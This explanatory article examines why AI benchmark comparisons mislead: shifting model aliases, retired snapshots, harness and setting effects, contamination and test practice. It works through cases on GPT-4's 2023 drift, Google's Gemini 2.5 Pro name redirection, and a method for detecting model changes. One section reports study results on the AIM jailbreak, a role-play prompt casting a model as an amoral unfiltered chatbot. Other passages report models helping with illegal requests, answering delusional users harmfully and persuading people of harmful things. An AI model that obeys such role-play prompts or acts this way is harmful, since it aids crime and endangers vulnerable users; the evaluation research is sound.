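# Moving baselines and late entries in comparisons of AI models

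## What has to stay fixed in a comparison of AI models

Companies, researchers and governments judge AI models largely by comparison. A developer runs a new model through a benchmark, a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule, and compares the result with a baseline, which is the score of an earlier or rival model. People use these comparisons to choose a product, to estimate how fast AI is improving and to rank laboratories by the safety of their models. All of these uses depend on the assumption that the scores differ because the models differ. That assumption fails when the baseline has moved, or when the newer model could be prepared for the test and the older one could not.

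Suppose a company publishes a score of 60 for its model. Some months later it puts a different version behind the same name, and that version scores 55 on the same test. A rival then releases a model that scores 70, of which 4 points come from practice on this kind of test. An evaluator who reruns the test on the first company's model finds a gain of 15 points, while one who uses the published score finds a gain of 10. Without the practice, the gain over the published score would be 6.

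### The reported gain as a sum

Each of these figures is a sum of the same five terms:

*reported gain = true difference + model version + harness and settings + test version + knowledge of the test*

The true difference is the gap we would measure if the original old model and the new one took the same test under the same conditions after equal preparation. The other terms are differences in those conditions, counted as positive when they favour the new model. Model version is the shift that arises when the old model's name no longer refers to that model. The harness is the software that supplies a model's prompts and tools and handles earlier text during a test. Settings include reasoning effort, which controls how much a model computes before it answers. Test version covers questions that the benchmark's owners have corrected, replaced or dropped. Knowledge of the test is whatever the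 new model gained because the test, or feedback from it, already existed when developers built the model.

| Term | Rerun of the old name | Published score | Published score, practice removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| True difference | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Model version | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Harness and settings | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Test version | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Knowledge of the test | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| **Reported gain** | **15** | **10** | **6** |

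A published score usually comes from someone else's harness, and perhaps from an earlier edition of the test. Rerunning the model lets an evaluator keep the harness and test edition fixed, but the model itself may have changed since the score was published.

Each of the three totals is valid on its own. A customer choosing between the two names today is choosing between 55 and 70. Someone who wants to know how far the technology has come since the old model's release needs the 6.

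### Names, snapshots and aliases

Most leading models are hosted, meaning they run on the provider's computers and the customer never holds the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). The customer's program sends some text and a model name to the provider's servers, which look up what the name currently stands for, run that model and return the answer.

Some model names refer to a snapshot, which is one fixed version of a model. Others are aliases, which the provider can point to different snapshots over time. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` is a snapshot, while `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version. Google changes the model behind `gemini-flash-latest` with every new release of that type. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a survey of nine providers, reports that the name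 `deepseek-chat` stayed in use through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Only two of the nine providers publish a central list of which snapshot each alias points to.

You can't reliably tell from a model's name whether it refers to a fixed snapshot or an alias. Anthropic dropped the dates from its snapshot names starting with the Claude 4.6 generation, so `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a snapshot even though it has the same form as the older alias.

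Even a snapshot may fix less than an evaluator wants. Anthropic says that the weights behind a model name stay constant, but that changes to the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. Google says only that its stable models "usually don't change". The word "model" is used loosely for GPT-5, which *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) describes as a fast model, a deeper reasoning model and a router that sends each request to one of them.

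Abraham and Bucknall separate changes to the model from changes to the system around it, such as system prompts, classifiers, routing and computing budgets. They treat differences between a company's chatbot and its programming interface as a third layer. A change to any of these counts as a silent update if no public notice ties it to a named version and a date. Models with the same name can also behave differently on different hosts, because Microsoft's Azure service filters content by default for OpenAI's models and OpenAI's own interface does not.

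The version term can be positive or negative. In the example, the model behind the old name got worse, which made the new model's gain look larger than it was. If the company had instead raised its model's score to 65, a rerun would have shown a gain of 5 instead of the true 6. Researchers measured large changes in GPT-4 between March and June 2023.

### When the old model is gone

An evaluator who knows the exact snapshot can rerun it only while the provider still serves it. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* states that requests to retired models fail. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was retired on 30 November 2026, under both its dated name and its alias. OpenAI's *Deprecations* records the shutdown of `gpt-4-0314`, the March 2023 snapshot of GPT-4, on 26 March 2026. It also schedules the shutdown of the June 2023 snapshot for 23 October 2026 and of the first GPT-5 snapshot for 11 December 2026.

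Companies say they retire old models because keeping them available is expensive. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* cites cost and complexity, and acknowledges that retirement limits research. There are partial remedies. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models and hopes to make the models public again eventually. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity after a shutdown date. Cloud companies set their own retirement dates, and Amazon's Bedrock service listed Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic removed it from its own interface. Models with downloadable weights mostly avoid the problem because anyone can keep a copy.

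Once a hosted model is retired, though, outsiders usually have only the published 60. They can no longer run the old model in today's harness or on today's edition of the test. They can put the new model through the old procedure if someone kept the old software and questions, but settings disappear as well. Many older test procedures specify a temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. Anthropic removed that setting from the version of its interface dated 21 October 2026, and its models from Claude 4.7 onward reject any non-default value even through earlier versions.

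### Harness, settings and test version

Changing the harness can shift a model's score by as much as the whole gain in the example. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The paper also cites swings of up to nearly 48 points for a single model on a related test.

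Smaller choices also affect scores. Epoch AI, a research group, compared four software libraries for running standard tests and found that they used different prompts and temperatures. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that one model's score ranged from 74 to 80% depending on the configuration. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, Anthropic kept the model, harness and tasks the same and varied only the computing resources available to the test environment, and success rates rose as those resources increased.

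Some of the variation between harnesses may be noise. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) argues that a harness effect means little until someone compares it with a rerun of the same model in the same harness with nothing changed. No harness led consistently across the seven models in that study. The paper also cites earlier work in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one, which suggests that some reported harness effects are differences in how well someone connected the harness to the benchmark.

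A more serious problem with the sum is that it treats the harness as a fixed number of points to subtract. *MedicalHarness* (2026) splits the variation in scores into four parts: the model, the harness, the interaction between them, and repeated runs. The interaction arises because a harness suits some models better than others. The paper measures how much the harness matters by the "harness share", which is the harness and interaction parts added together and divided by the total variation. When the interaction is large, the true difference of 6 holds only for the harness used to measure it, and another harness might give 2 or 9.

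Changes to the test itself are easier to see, since benchmark owners often number their editions. Terminal-Bench, for example, exists as 1.0, 2.0 and 2.1, and a score on one edition can't serve as a baseline for a score on another. Unannounced changes to which questions count distort comparisons less. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) rescored models on selected subsets of questions from five benchmarks. The overall rankings stayed close to the originals (rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.95), but the order of nearly tied models could depend on the selection. They advise against reading much into gaps of less than one point.

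### What a late entry can know

A late entry is a model trained or submitted after the test, or feedback from it, became available. It can have three advantages over the models already on the list.

Developers train AI models on vast collections of web text, which can include a benchmark's questions and answers once they are public. This is called contamination, and the points it adds to a model's score don't indicate how the model would do on new questions.

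It may have practised the task. A developer can train a model on thousands of problems of the same type without using a single test question. The team behind *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), for instance, checked all 1,535 of its practice tasks for overlap with 3,251 test items. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured what such practice is worth. They took 56 base models, meaning models without later tuning for chat, and fitted each one's accuracy *A* as

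*A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r*

where *C* is the computing power spent on training, *c* is the point at which scores start to rise above chance, *r* is the score from guessing, and *N* is 1 for models from after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. The coefficient *θ* is then the newer models' advantage at equal computing power. It came to about 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 19 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

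The researchers then trained every model on the same data, roughly 100,000 multiple-choice examples for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage became small and statistically insignificant. Memorised questions seem to explain the smaller part of that advantage. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no apparent advantage in the usual format, but one appeared when the researchers reformatted the questions as MMLU-style multiple choice.

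Some differences between models remain after equal practice. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) compared an open mathematics model with versions that various teams had tuned for reasoning. The tuned versions' published scores were 27 points higher on average. Wang and Heckel then trained all the models briefly on the test's questions, and the average gap almost vanished. This training used one correct answer and otherwise rewarded agreement with the model's majority answer. A model trained on the outputs of the stronger DeepSeek-R1 still kept a consistent lead.

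Finally, a late entry's makers may have used feedback from the leaderboard. They can choose training data by its effect on benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that Google did this for Gemma and Meta did it for Llama 3. Makers can also submit several candidates and publish the best, as Meta did with private variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. Luck alone then raises the score. If ten equally able candidates each get a score with a random error of about 2 points (one standard deviation), the best score will on average be 3 points above the score their ability merits.

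People use a benchmark, which is a sample of work, to make claims about work outside the sample. A better model does better on that work too, but gains from memorised answers or from luck in picking the best candidate do not carry over. People disagree about practising for the test. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues say explicitly that it is not malpractice, and a customer whose work resembles the test benefits from the 4 points in the example, but a reader would be wrong to take them for a general advance. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems compares the problem to choosing between a worse student who crammed for the exam and a better one who did not.

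Outsiders can rarely make the correction for hosted models, because they would have to train the old model further to give it equal practice. OpenAI's self-serve service for further training closed to new customers in May 2026 and will stop accepting new jobs from existing customers in January 2027. An evaluator can often find the 15 and the 10 but has to estimate the 6.

### Ranking error and trend error

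How much this matters depends on whether the reader wants to know how the models rank or how often each one succeeds. If a lenient scoring rule gives every model 5 extra points, the scores are too high but the ranking is still correct. Hardt observes that when image recognition was the field's main contest, accuracy figures did not carry over from one dataset to another but the order of the models mostly did, and that this stability served the field well.

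However, the same setting can affect models differently. *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports that changing the harness for every model can reverse their ranking within a benchmark. Unequal preparation can also reverse a ranking. This happens when the error favors the weaker of two models by more than the true gap between them.

Trends are more fragile, because an error can distort the rate of improvement without changing the order of the models. Suppose the best model's true score rises by 3 points a year, from 50 to 53, 56 and 59. Suppose also that knowledge of the test adds 0, 1, 3 and then 6 points, as practice material accumulates. The published scores are then 50, 54, 59 and 65. The order is still correct, but steady progress looks like acceleration, with yearly gains of 4, 5 and 6 points. The 7 and 19 points that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found are an error of this type, because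 they depend on a model's date. After the correction, newer models offered only modest improvements for the computing power used on them.

A change in how AI models are measured can also shift a trend. In January 2026, for example, such a change led the evaluator METR to revise its estimates of how long a task the models can complete. When a forecaster extends the shifted trend, the error in it grows with every year of the forecast.

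## GPT-4 in March and June 2023

On 13 June 2023 OpenAI announced new versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models behind its chatbot ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), requests for `gpt-4` would go to the new version from 27 June, but customers could keep the March version by specifying `gpt-4-0314`. By then many users were convinced that GPT-4 had got worse since its release. Some believed a rumour that OpenAI had degraded it to save on computing costs, which the company denied.

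In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), three computer scientists at Stanford and Berkeley, gave the March and June snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same questions. They set the temperature low (0.1) to limit randomness. Their first draft, released on 18 July, covered four tasks. The expanded version has eight tests covering seven kinds of task, including two tests in mathematics.

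| Test (number of questions) | What the percentage counts | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite (1,000) | Correct | 84.0 | 51.1 | 49.6 | 76.2 |
| Counting happy numbers (500) | Correct | 83.6 | 35.2 | 30.6 | 48.2 |
| Sensitive questions (100) | Answered directly | 21.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| Opinion survey (1,506) | Answered | 97.6 | 23.4 | 94.3 | 96.7 |
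| Questions needing several sources (7,405) | Exact match | 1.2 | 37.8 | 22.8 | 14.0 |
| Writing code (50) | Accepted as written | 52.0 | 10.0 | 22.0 | 2.0 |
| US medical licensing exam (340) | Correct | 86.6 | 82.1 | 54.3 | 54.7 |
| Visual puzzles (467) | Exact match | 24.6 | 27.2 | 10.9 | 14.3 |

The paper's text and charts disagree by up to about two points on a few of these figures, and the table follows the charts.

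The two models often moved in opposite directions, and the size of the change depended heavily on the task. On the medical exam, 12.2% of GPT-4's answers changed, but its score fell by only 4.5 points because the June version corrected some of the March version's mistakes while making new ones. Chen and colleagues also cite ChatLog, a project that tracked ChatGPT over time on common benchmarks and mostly found shifts below 5%.

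Randomness explains little of the larger changes. GPT-3.5 answered 27% of the survey questions differently in June than in March, whereas two runs of the same version disagreed on 2.8% (March) and 7.0% (June). *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes those reruns as the closest published counterpart to its own check for false alarms.

### Two sets of figures for prime numbers

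In the first draft, GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers appeared to fall from 97.6% to 2.4%, a much more dramatic result than the one in the table. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* opened with those figures, and some other outlets declared that ChatGPT was getting stupider.

All 500 numbers in that test were prime, so the right answer was always yes. Arvind Narayanan, a computer science professor at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, then a doctoral student there, noticed this and tested the models on 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes (*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, 2023). The March GPT-4 almost always guessed prime, and the June GPT-4 almost always guessed composite. They concluded that none of the four models could do the task and that only the usual guess had changed.

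A model that can't distinguish primes from composites and always answers "prime" scores 100% on a test of 500 primes. If an update makes it always answer "composite", it scores 0% on the same numbers, although its ability to distinguish the two hasn't changed. On a test of 500 primes and 500 composites, it scores 50% both before and after the update.

Chen and colleagues added 500 composites on 1 August, according to the changelog of their data repository, *LLM Drifts*. The paper's breakdown of the answers shows how the old figures fit inside the new ones:

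| | Correct on primes | Correct on composites | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "prime" | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Always answers "composite" | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-4, March | 97.6% | 70.4% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4, June | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |

The June version behaves almost exactly like a model that always answers "composite". The March version scored 34 points more than a fixed guess would, so its result is harder to explain that way. Balancing the test between primes and composites reduced the drop in accuracy from March to June from 95 points to 33.

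The two teams probably disagree about the March version because they used different composites. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000. Narayanan and Kapoor left out any number with a factor below 30, so that a model couldn't get the answer from the last digit. About two thirds of the composites in that range are even or end in 5. A model that checked only for those endings and otherwise answered "prime" would score about 84% on the balanced test, as the March version did. The match may be a coincidence, but both results would make sense if the March version could spot easy composites and guessed "prime" for the rest.

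### Working step by step

The prompt told the models to think step by step before answering, a standard way to improve answers to reasoning problems. The March version of GPT-4 did so, and its responses averaged 638 characters. The June version's responses averaged about four characters, the length of "[No]". When the researchers left out the instruction, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, so most of the March version's lead came from the written steps.

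Narayanan and Kapoor also found that the steps had disappeared, but they doubted that the model had ever carried out the steps it wrote. When asked whether 19,997 is prime, the March version listed every prime it would need to try as a divisor, then said that none of them divided the number, without showing any divisions. Chen and colleagues checked eight of its answers by hand and found the logic mostly sound and seven of the conclusions correct. Their appendix includes examples that support both views. For 2,647, the model ruled out 2, 3 and 5 by simple rules and wrote out a quotient for every divisor from 7 upwards. For 4,323, it wrote that dividing by 3 gives 1,441 "with a remainder", although the division is exact, and concluded that the number is prime.

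The happy numbers test is better evidence that the steps made a difference, because a model can't score well on it by habitually answering yes or no. A number is happy if repeatedly adding up the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 is happy because 1 + 9 = 10 and 1 + 0 = 1. Each question asked how many happy numbers lie in a short interval. The March GPT-4 got 83.6% right with the step-by-step instruction and 27.0% without it. The June version got 35.2% with it and 32.0% without it, mostly by answering that there was exactly one. The June version was therefore slightly ahead without the instruction and far behind with it.

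### The code test

For the code test, Chen and colleagues took 50 recent easy problems from LeetCode, a website for programming practice, and submitted each model's raw output to the site's automatic judge. GPT-4's success rate fell from 52% to 10%.

Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the test checked whether the output ran, not whether the code was correct. This is slightly unfair to the paper, which counted an output as "directly executable" only if it was valid Python and passed the judge's tests. The core of the objection is still right. The prompt asked for code only, but the June version wrapped its code in the quotation marks that make it display neatly in a chat window, so the judge rejected those outputs whether or not the code inside them was correct.

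In the expanded paper, Chen and colleagues removed the extra text and submitted the code again. The March version of GPT-4 still scored 52%, but the June version's score rose from 10% to 70%, putting it 18 points ahead instead of 42 behind. With only 50 problems, that lead amounts to nine problems and could partly be luck, but nothing here suggests that the June version wrote worse code. GPT-3.5 had originally dropped from 22% in March to 2% in June, but without the extra text it scored 46% and 48%.

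*Evaluating Diverse Large Language Models for Automatic and General Bug Reproduction* (2023) reports the same problem with another group's software. With the same prompt, the March version of GPT-3.5 reproduced 164 software bugs from written reports, and the June version reproduced only 72. The June version wrote whole test files, but the group's software expected single test methods. After the group moved the examples in its prompt and stressed the required format, the June version reproduced 168.

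Formatting can also create an apparent improvement in research ability. GPT-4's score on questions needing several sources rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June, but the tool that ran the test accepted responses only in a set format, which the March version often failed to follow. In the example Chen and colleagues print, the March version had found the right answer, but the tool returned an error.

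### Capability and behaviour

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capabilities, which are what it can do under a suitable prompt, from its behaviour, which is what it does in response to the prompt it gets. They argue that models acquire capabilities mainly in pre-training, the months-long first stage that companies never repeat for a given model. Fine-tuning, the cheaper training that follows, shapes behaviour, and companies do it regularly. One should therefore expect a model's behaviour to shift between versions while its capabilities stay largely the same. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) makes a related distinction between a capability, a hidden property that predicts success across tasks, and a propensity, a systematic tendency to produce some behaviour. It warns that tests often mix up the two.

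The code results fit this account well. The mathematics results leave more room for doubt, because the paper does not include a prompt that got the June GPT-4 to write out its steps. If such a prompt existed, the model still had the ability, but if none did, the distinction between lost ability and changed behavior makes little practical difference. Narayanan and Kapoor claimed only that the study gave no evidence of lost capability, not that GPT-4 had lost none. Zou told Scientific American that it was very hard to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse. Zaharia confirmed that the team was not alleging deliberate degradation.

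Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) later asked in a talk whether a test measures something intrinsic to the model or an artefact of the prompt. A comparison over time that keeps the prompt fixed can favour the older version, because people had written the prompts and software of early 2023 around the models available then. A new version could do badly with them simply because it needed slightly different wording.

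None of this helps someone who relied on the service name. A program that asked for `gpt-4` on 26 June and again on 28 June could get different results from the same prompt, and it might well have stopped working if it passed GPT-4's code straight to another program. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that knowing the capability still exists is little comfort to a frustrated user. Zou told VentureBeat, in *Not just in your head*, that a sudden change in behaviour could break a company's entire pipeline.

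When GPT-4 is the baseline, the result of a comparison depends on the scoring rule as well as the date. Suppose a rival model scores 60% on the code test whether or not extra text is removed from its output. It beats the March GPT-4 by 8 points under either rule. It beats the June version by 50 points on raw output but trails it by 10 points once the extra text is removed. A researcher who identified the baseline only as "GPT-4" could have reported any of these three gaps.

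OpenAI responded on 20 July by adding a note to its June announcement. It said that most of its metrics had improved but some tasks might have got worse, and that this was why it let customers pin a dated version, which it would not change. It also extended support for the March versions from September 2023 to at least June 2024. The March GPT-4 stayed available until March 2026.

This reply was fair about the name. OpenAI had announced the switch two weeks ahead, with a date and version names, so the update was not silent. But OpenAI described new features and did not mention that GPT-4 would stop showing its work or start wrapping its code. The programmer Simon Willison doubted that GPT-4 had declined at all, but still thought the lack of release notes might be the biggest story (Willison 2023). Outsiders could find out what had changed only by testing both snapshots.

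### Sensitive questions and the jailbreak prompt

The distinction between capability and behaviour protects safety scores less. A test of whether a model will help with a crime measures its behaviour, so a change in behaviour is a change in what is being tested.

Chen and colleagues wrote 100 questions that the models were not supposed to answer directly, such as a request for ways to make money by breaking the law, and labelled every response by hand. They then repeated the questions inside a jailbreak prompt, a text designed to get a model past its restrictions. The prompt, AIM ("always intelligent and Machiavellian"), tells the model to play an amoral chatbot without filters.

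| Direct answers to sensitive questions | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, asked plainly | 21% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5, asked plainly | 2% | 8% |
| GPT-4, with the jailbreak prompt | 78% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5, with the jailbreak prompt | 100% | 96% |

An evaluator who asked the questions plainly in March would have ranked GPT-3.5 as clearly safer. By June GPT-4 was slightly ahead, answering 5 questions out of 100 to GPT-3.5's 8, but that difference is too small to rank them. With the jailbreak prompt, GPT-4 did better on both dates, and its lead grew from 22 points to 65.

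The researchers guessed that OpenAI had added a stronger safety layer to GPT-4. They also noticed that its responses had shrunk from more than 600 characters to about 140, partly because it had largely stopped explaining its refusals. The fall from 78% to 31% may overstate how much harder GPT-4 had become to manipulate. AIM was the most popular entry in a large public collection of jailbreaks, so OpenAI could have trained the June version to resist it specifically. The researchers tried no other jailbreak that could show whether GPT-4 had become more resistant in general.

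Researchers have since found larger reversals. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared results from August and October 2025 for the same model name, GPT-5, on a test of how chatbots respond to users who may be losing touch with reality. Harmful behaviour outweighed helpful behaviour by about ten to one in August, and helpful behaviour outweighed harmful behaviour by a similar ratio in October. Different teams ran the two tests, but GPT-4o scored about the same both times, so a difference in procedure is a less likely explanation.

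Google's models have shown similarly large changes between releases. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) tested three releases of Gemini 2.5 Pro on requests to persuade people of harmful things. The May 2025 release attempted this very often on extreme topics, and the June release attempted it much less often.

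## The Gemini 2.5 Pro name that changed models in May 2025

In 2023 a customer who wanted to keep the old GPT-4 could ask for it by its dated name. The same precaution failed for users of Gemini 2.5 Pro in May 2025, when Google made a dated name return a different model.

On 6 May, Google released `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06`, an update it promoted mainly for coding. It had started charging for the model a month earlier under the name `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25`, as Willison noted in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview pricing*. Near the end, the announcement, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* (Kilpatrick, 2025), mentions that the March version "now points to the most recent version (05-06)", so customers would get the new model automatically. Willison (2025), in a post with the same title, wrote that he had rushed out software to support the new name before he reached that sentence. He disliked that a name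 with a clear date in it could suddenly point to a new model.

Other developers discovered the change through their own programs. Google's servers return a version field with every answer. In a forum thread called *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction* (2025), one developer posted the data from a request for the March model, and the version field read `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06`. The rest of the data suggests why the program had stopped working. The exchange used 17,112 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), including 8,920 for the prompt. The remaining 8,192 match the default output limit, so the new model had apparently reached the limit while it was still reasoning. Another developer in the thread fixed the same problem by raising the limit to about 32,000. A later poster had spent hours looking for a mistake in his own code.

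Google disclosed the redirection with a named version and a date, though developers called it silent. It did so only on the day of the change, whereas OpenAI had given two weeks' notice for GPT-4.

### What a date in a name promises

In its documentation as of March 2025, Google warned that experimental models were unsuitable for production use and that it could swap one for another without notice. The developer who started the forum thread, posting as H_Express, accepted that preview models carried the same risk. One reply argued that this settled the matter, since preview models are routinely replaced by newer versions.

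H_Express answered that Google had done this only with undated names. A date in the name lets customers know which model to expect, and it has no purpose if `03-25` can mean the model of 6 May. OpenAI and Anthropic treated dated names as fixed. Researchers also couldn't simply avoid preview models, because stable releases often came months later and public benchmarks mostly tested the previews.

Google probably acted within its terms, but the developers were right about the name. Google could have withdrawn the March model without pointing its name to a different model. One developer in the thread would have preferred that, because the owner of a program that fails outright learns immediately that something has changed.

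The thread's title was later edited to record Google's formal response after eight days. In a related thread, *Massive Regression*, a product manager for the Gemini API acknowledged that developers needed "sufficient heads up" before a change, and promised early notice of any switch and clear guidelines on the stability of model names. After Google's next update in June, a participant in the original thread complained that the company still hadn't explained what its model names meant.

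Google's current policy promises two weeks' notice by email before it changes the model behind a "latest" alias, and at least two weeks' notice before it retires a preview model. It does not promise that a dated preview name will always return the same model. Google's release notes, together with Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies the most recent ones, show that redirection has become routine and now extends to stable names:

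| Name requested | Model returned instead | From | Advance notice in Google's posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25` | `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06` | 6 May 2025 | None |
| `gemini-3-pro-preview` | `gemini-3.1-pro-preview` | 9 March 2026 | 11 days (of a shutdown) |
| `gemini-3.5-flash` | `gemini-3.6-flash` | 8 October 2026 | None |
| `gemini-2.5-pro` | `gemini-3.8-flash` | 1 December 2026 | 29 days |
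| `gemini-4-argon` | `gemini-4-carbon` | 15 December 2026 (planned) | 14 days |

Gemini 4 Argon became generally available on 13 October 2026, so its name will have returned that model for nine weeks. An evaluator who reruns an old `gemini-2.5-pro` script today gets an answer from Gemini 3.8 Flash, whereas a request for a retired Anthropic model returns an error.

### A comparison of a model with itself

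Because of the redirection, anyone who tested the March and May names side by side after 6 May was testing the May model twice. They would measure a gain of about zero whatever the true difference between the two models, because the version term in the sum exactly cancels that difference.

This seems to have happened on a public benchmark of how well models recall long works of fiction. H_Express reported that the March model had scored 90% on texts of 120,000 tokens, a record at the time. After the redirection, the chart showed nearly the same scores for both preview names. The free version of the March model, `gemini-2.5-pro-exp-03-25`, still had the original, much higher score. Google had not redirected that name, and a developer in *What is the status of Gemini Pro 03-25 (free) -> 05-06 remapping?* (2025) confirmed on 7 May that it still returned its own version. Without the free name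 on the chart, a reader would have concluded that the update made no difference to performance on long texts.

It is less clear whether the May model was worse overall. Many people in the thread thought so, and one of them counted lower scores on 10 of 12 benchmarks in a published comparison. But people who are happy with an update rarely join a complaint thread, and the May model ranked first on WebDev Arena, where people vote on web apps built by models. One developer got disappointing results from the May model on Rust programming tasks, then reran them at a temperature of 0.5 and found that it performed very well. As with GPT-4 in 2023, some of the apparent decline may have come from using settings that suited the older version.

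Google soon paused free access to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which removed the free name, but it still served the March model through Vertex AI, its platform for business customers. H_Express did not want to rely on the version field there, and tested the names with a fixed random seed and a temperature of 0. On Vertex AI the March and May preview names gave completely different outputs, while the two March names, free and paid, gave identical ones. The match between the March names suggests that chance variation did not cause the difference between March and May. The post does not include the number of prompts tested.

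### The cost figure that Aider could not correct

Aider is a coding tool whose developers run a public leaderboard. They have each model attempt 225 programming exercises and publish its success rate and the cost of the run. On 12 April 2025 they tested the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and reported a cost of $6.32. The leaderboard listed $111.03 for OpenAI's o3 at high reasoning effort, so o3 appeared to cost about 18 times as much.

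The $6.32 benchmark cost was wrong. Aider's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 03-25 benchmark cost* (2025) traces the error to litellm, a software package that connects Aider to different companies' models. The package had left out the model's reasoning tokens, which Google charges for.

A more obvious possible cause was an error in litellm's price list, which gave the price of Gemini's output as $1 per million tokens instead of $10. Aider's developers ruled this out by returning to the exact version of their software used in April. That version took its price from Aider's own list, which was correct, and when they entered a very high price there, the reported cost rose accordingly. They then tried successive versions of litellm until they found the one that started counting reasoning tokens.

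Litellm fixed its count on 21 April, and Aider released a version containing the fix on 5 May. Google redirected the March name the next day, so when Aider published its correction on 7 May, it could only remove the old figure and explain that the March model was no longer available for a rerun.

Aider's run of the May model cost about $37. At that price, Gemini would cost about a third as much as o3, which is still a large advantage but a much smaller one. The $37 is a poor substitute for the missing cost of the March run, though, because developers complained that the May version used far more reasoning tokens than the March one, so the March run could have cost well under $37.

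The forum posts were therefore right that Aider had found an error and could no longer correct it. They overstated the matter by calling this a retraction of Aider's findings on the March model, since Aider withdrew only the cost and kept the success rate. Google redirected the name on the interface Aider had used, but H_Express later found the March model on Vertex AI, so a rerun may have been possible after all.

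Aider made an ordinary accounting error that Google did not cause, but Google's redirection of the model name meant that the error left a permanent gap in the record. Aider found the error because it had saved the exact version of its own software, but it had no way to save the model.

### An alias that changes openly

The Chinese company DeepSeek has offered its main chat model under the name `deepseek-chat` since May 2024. Abraham and Bucknall counted ten releases behind that name, about two months apart on average. According to its changelog, DeepSeek kept the name so that existing programs would continue to work.

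The name "deepseek-chat" doesn't suggest a fixed model, and the model behind it changes often, so a score with no date could belong to any of those ten releases. If the score has a date, a reader can look up the release in the changelog and may be able to run that version again, since DeepSeek publishes the weights of many of its models.

The Gemini name was more likely to mislead a careful evaluator. Someone who wrote down the full dated name, as good practice requires, would still have recorded the wrong model for any test after 6 May. Saving the version field from each reply would have caught the problem. But Abraham and Bucknall point out that this field is only the provider's statement about what it served, so an outsider can't use it to check the provider.

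### Testing whether a model has changed

Outsiders can instead compare a service's answers at two dates. A language model doesn't give one fixed answer to a prompt. It assigns probabilities to many possible answers, so the comparison is between two probability distributions. If *P* is the distribution at the first date and *Q* the distribution at the second, the two hypotheses are:

*same model: P = Q for every prompt*

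*changed model: P ≠ Q for at least one prompt*

This test measures behaviour, so a model can count as changed even if its weights are the same. In 2025, for example, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak.

The difficulty is telling a real change from noise. Even with identical requests, a model's internal probabilities shift slightly, because providers process many customers' requests together and send them to different chips. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, developed a cheap method that allows for this. It relies on log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities a model gives to its possible next tokens. Some services return these for the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens. The method works as follows:

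1. Send the single letter "x" and ask for one token of output, with its log-probabilities. Repeat this several times at each date (ten times in the laboratory tests).
2. Average the log-probability of each token over the requests at each date. If a token is missing from one reply, use the lowest value in that reply.
3. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all *n* tokens: *S = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|*.
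4. Pool the replies from both dates, split them at random into two groups, and calculate *S* again. Repeat this many times.
5. Find the share of random splits with an *S* at least as large as the real one. If the share is very small, conclude that the model has changed.

Suppose three tokens have average log-probabilities of −0.5, −1.5 and −3.0 at the first date and −0.6, −1.4 and −3.4 at the second. The differences are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, so *S* is 0.2. If only 4 of 1,000 random splits reach 0.2, noise is an unlikely explanation.

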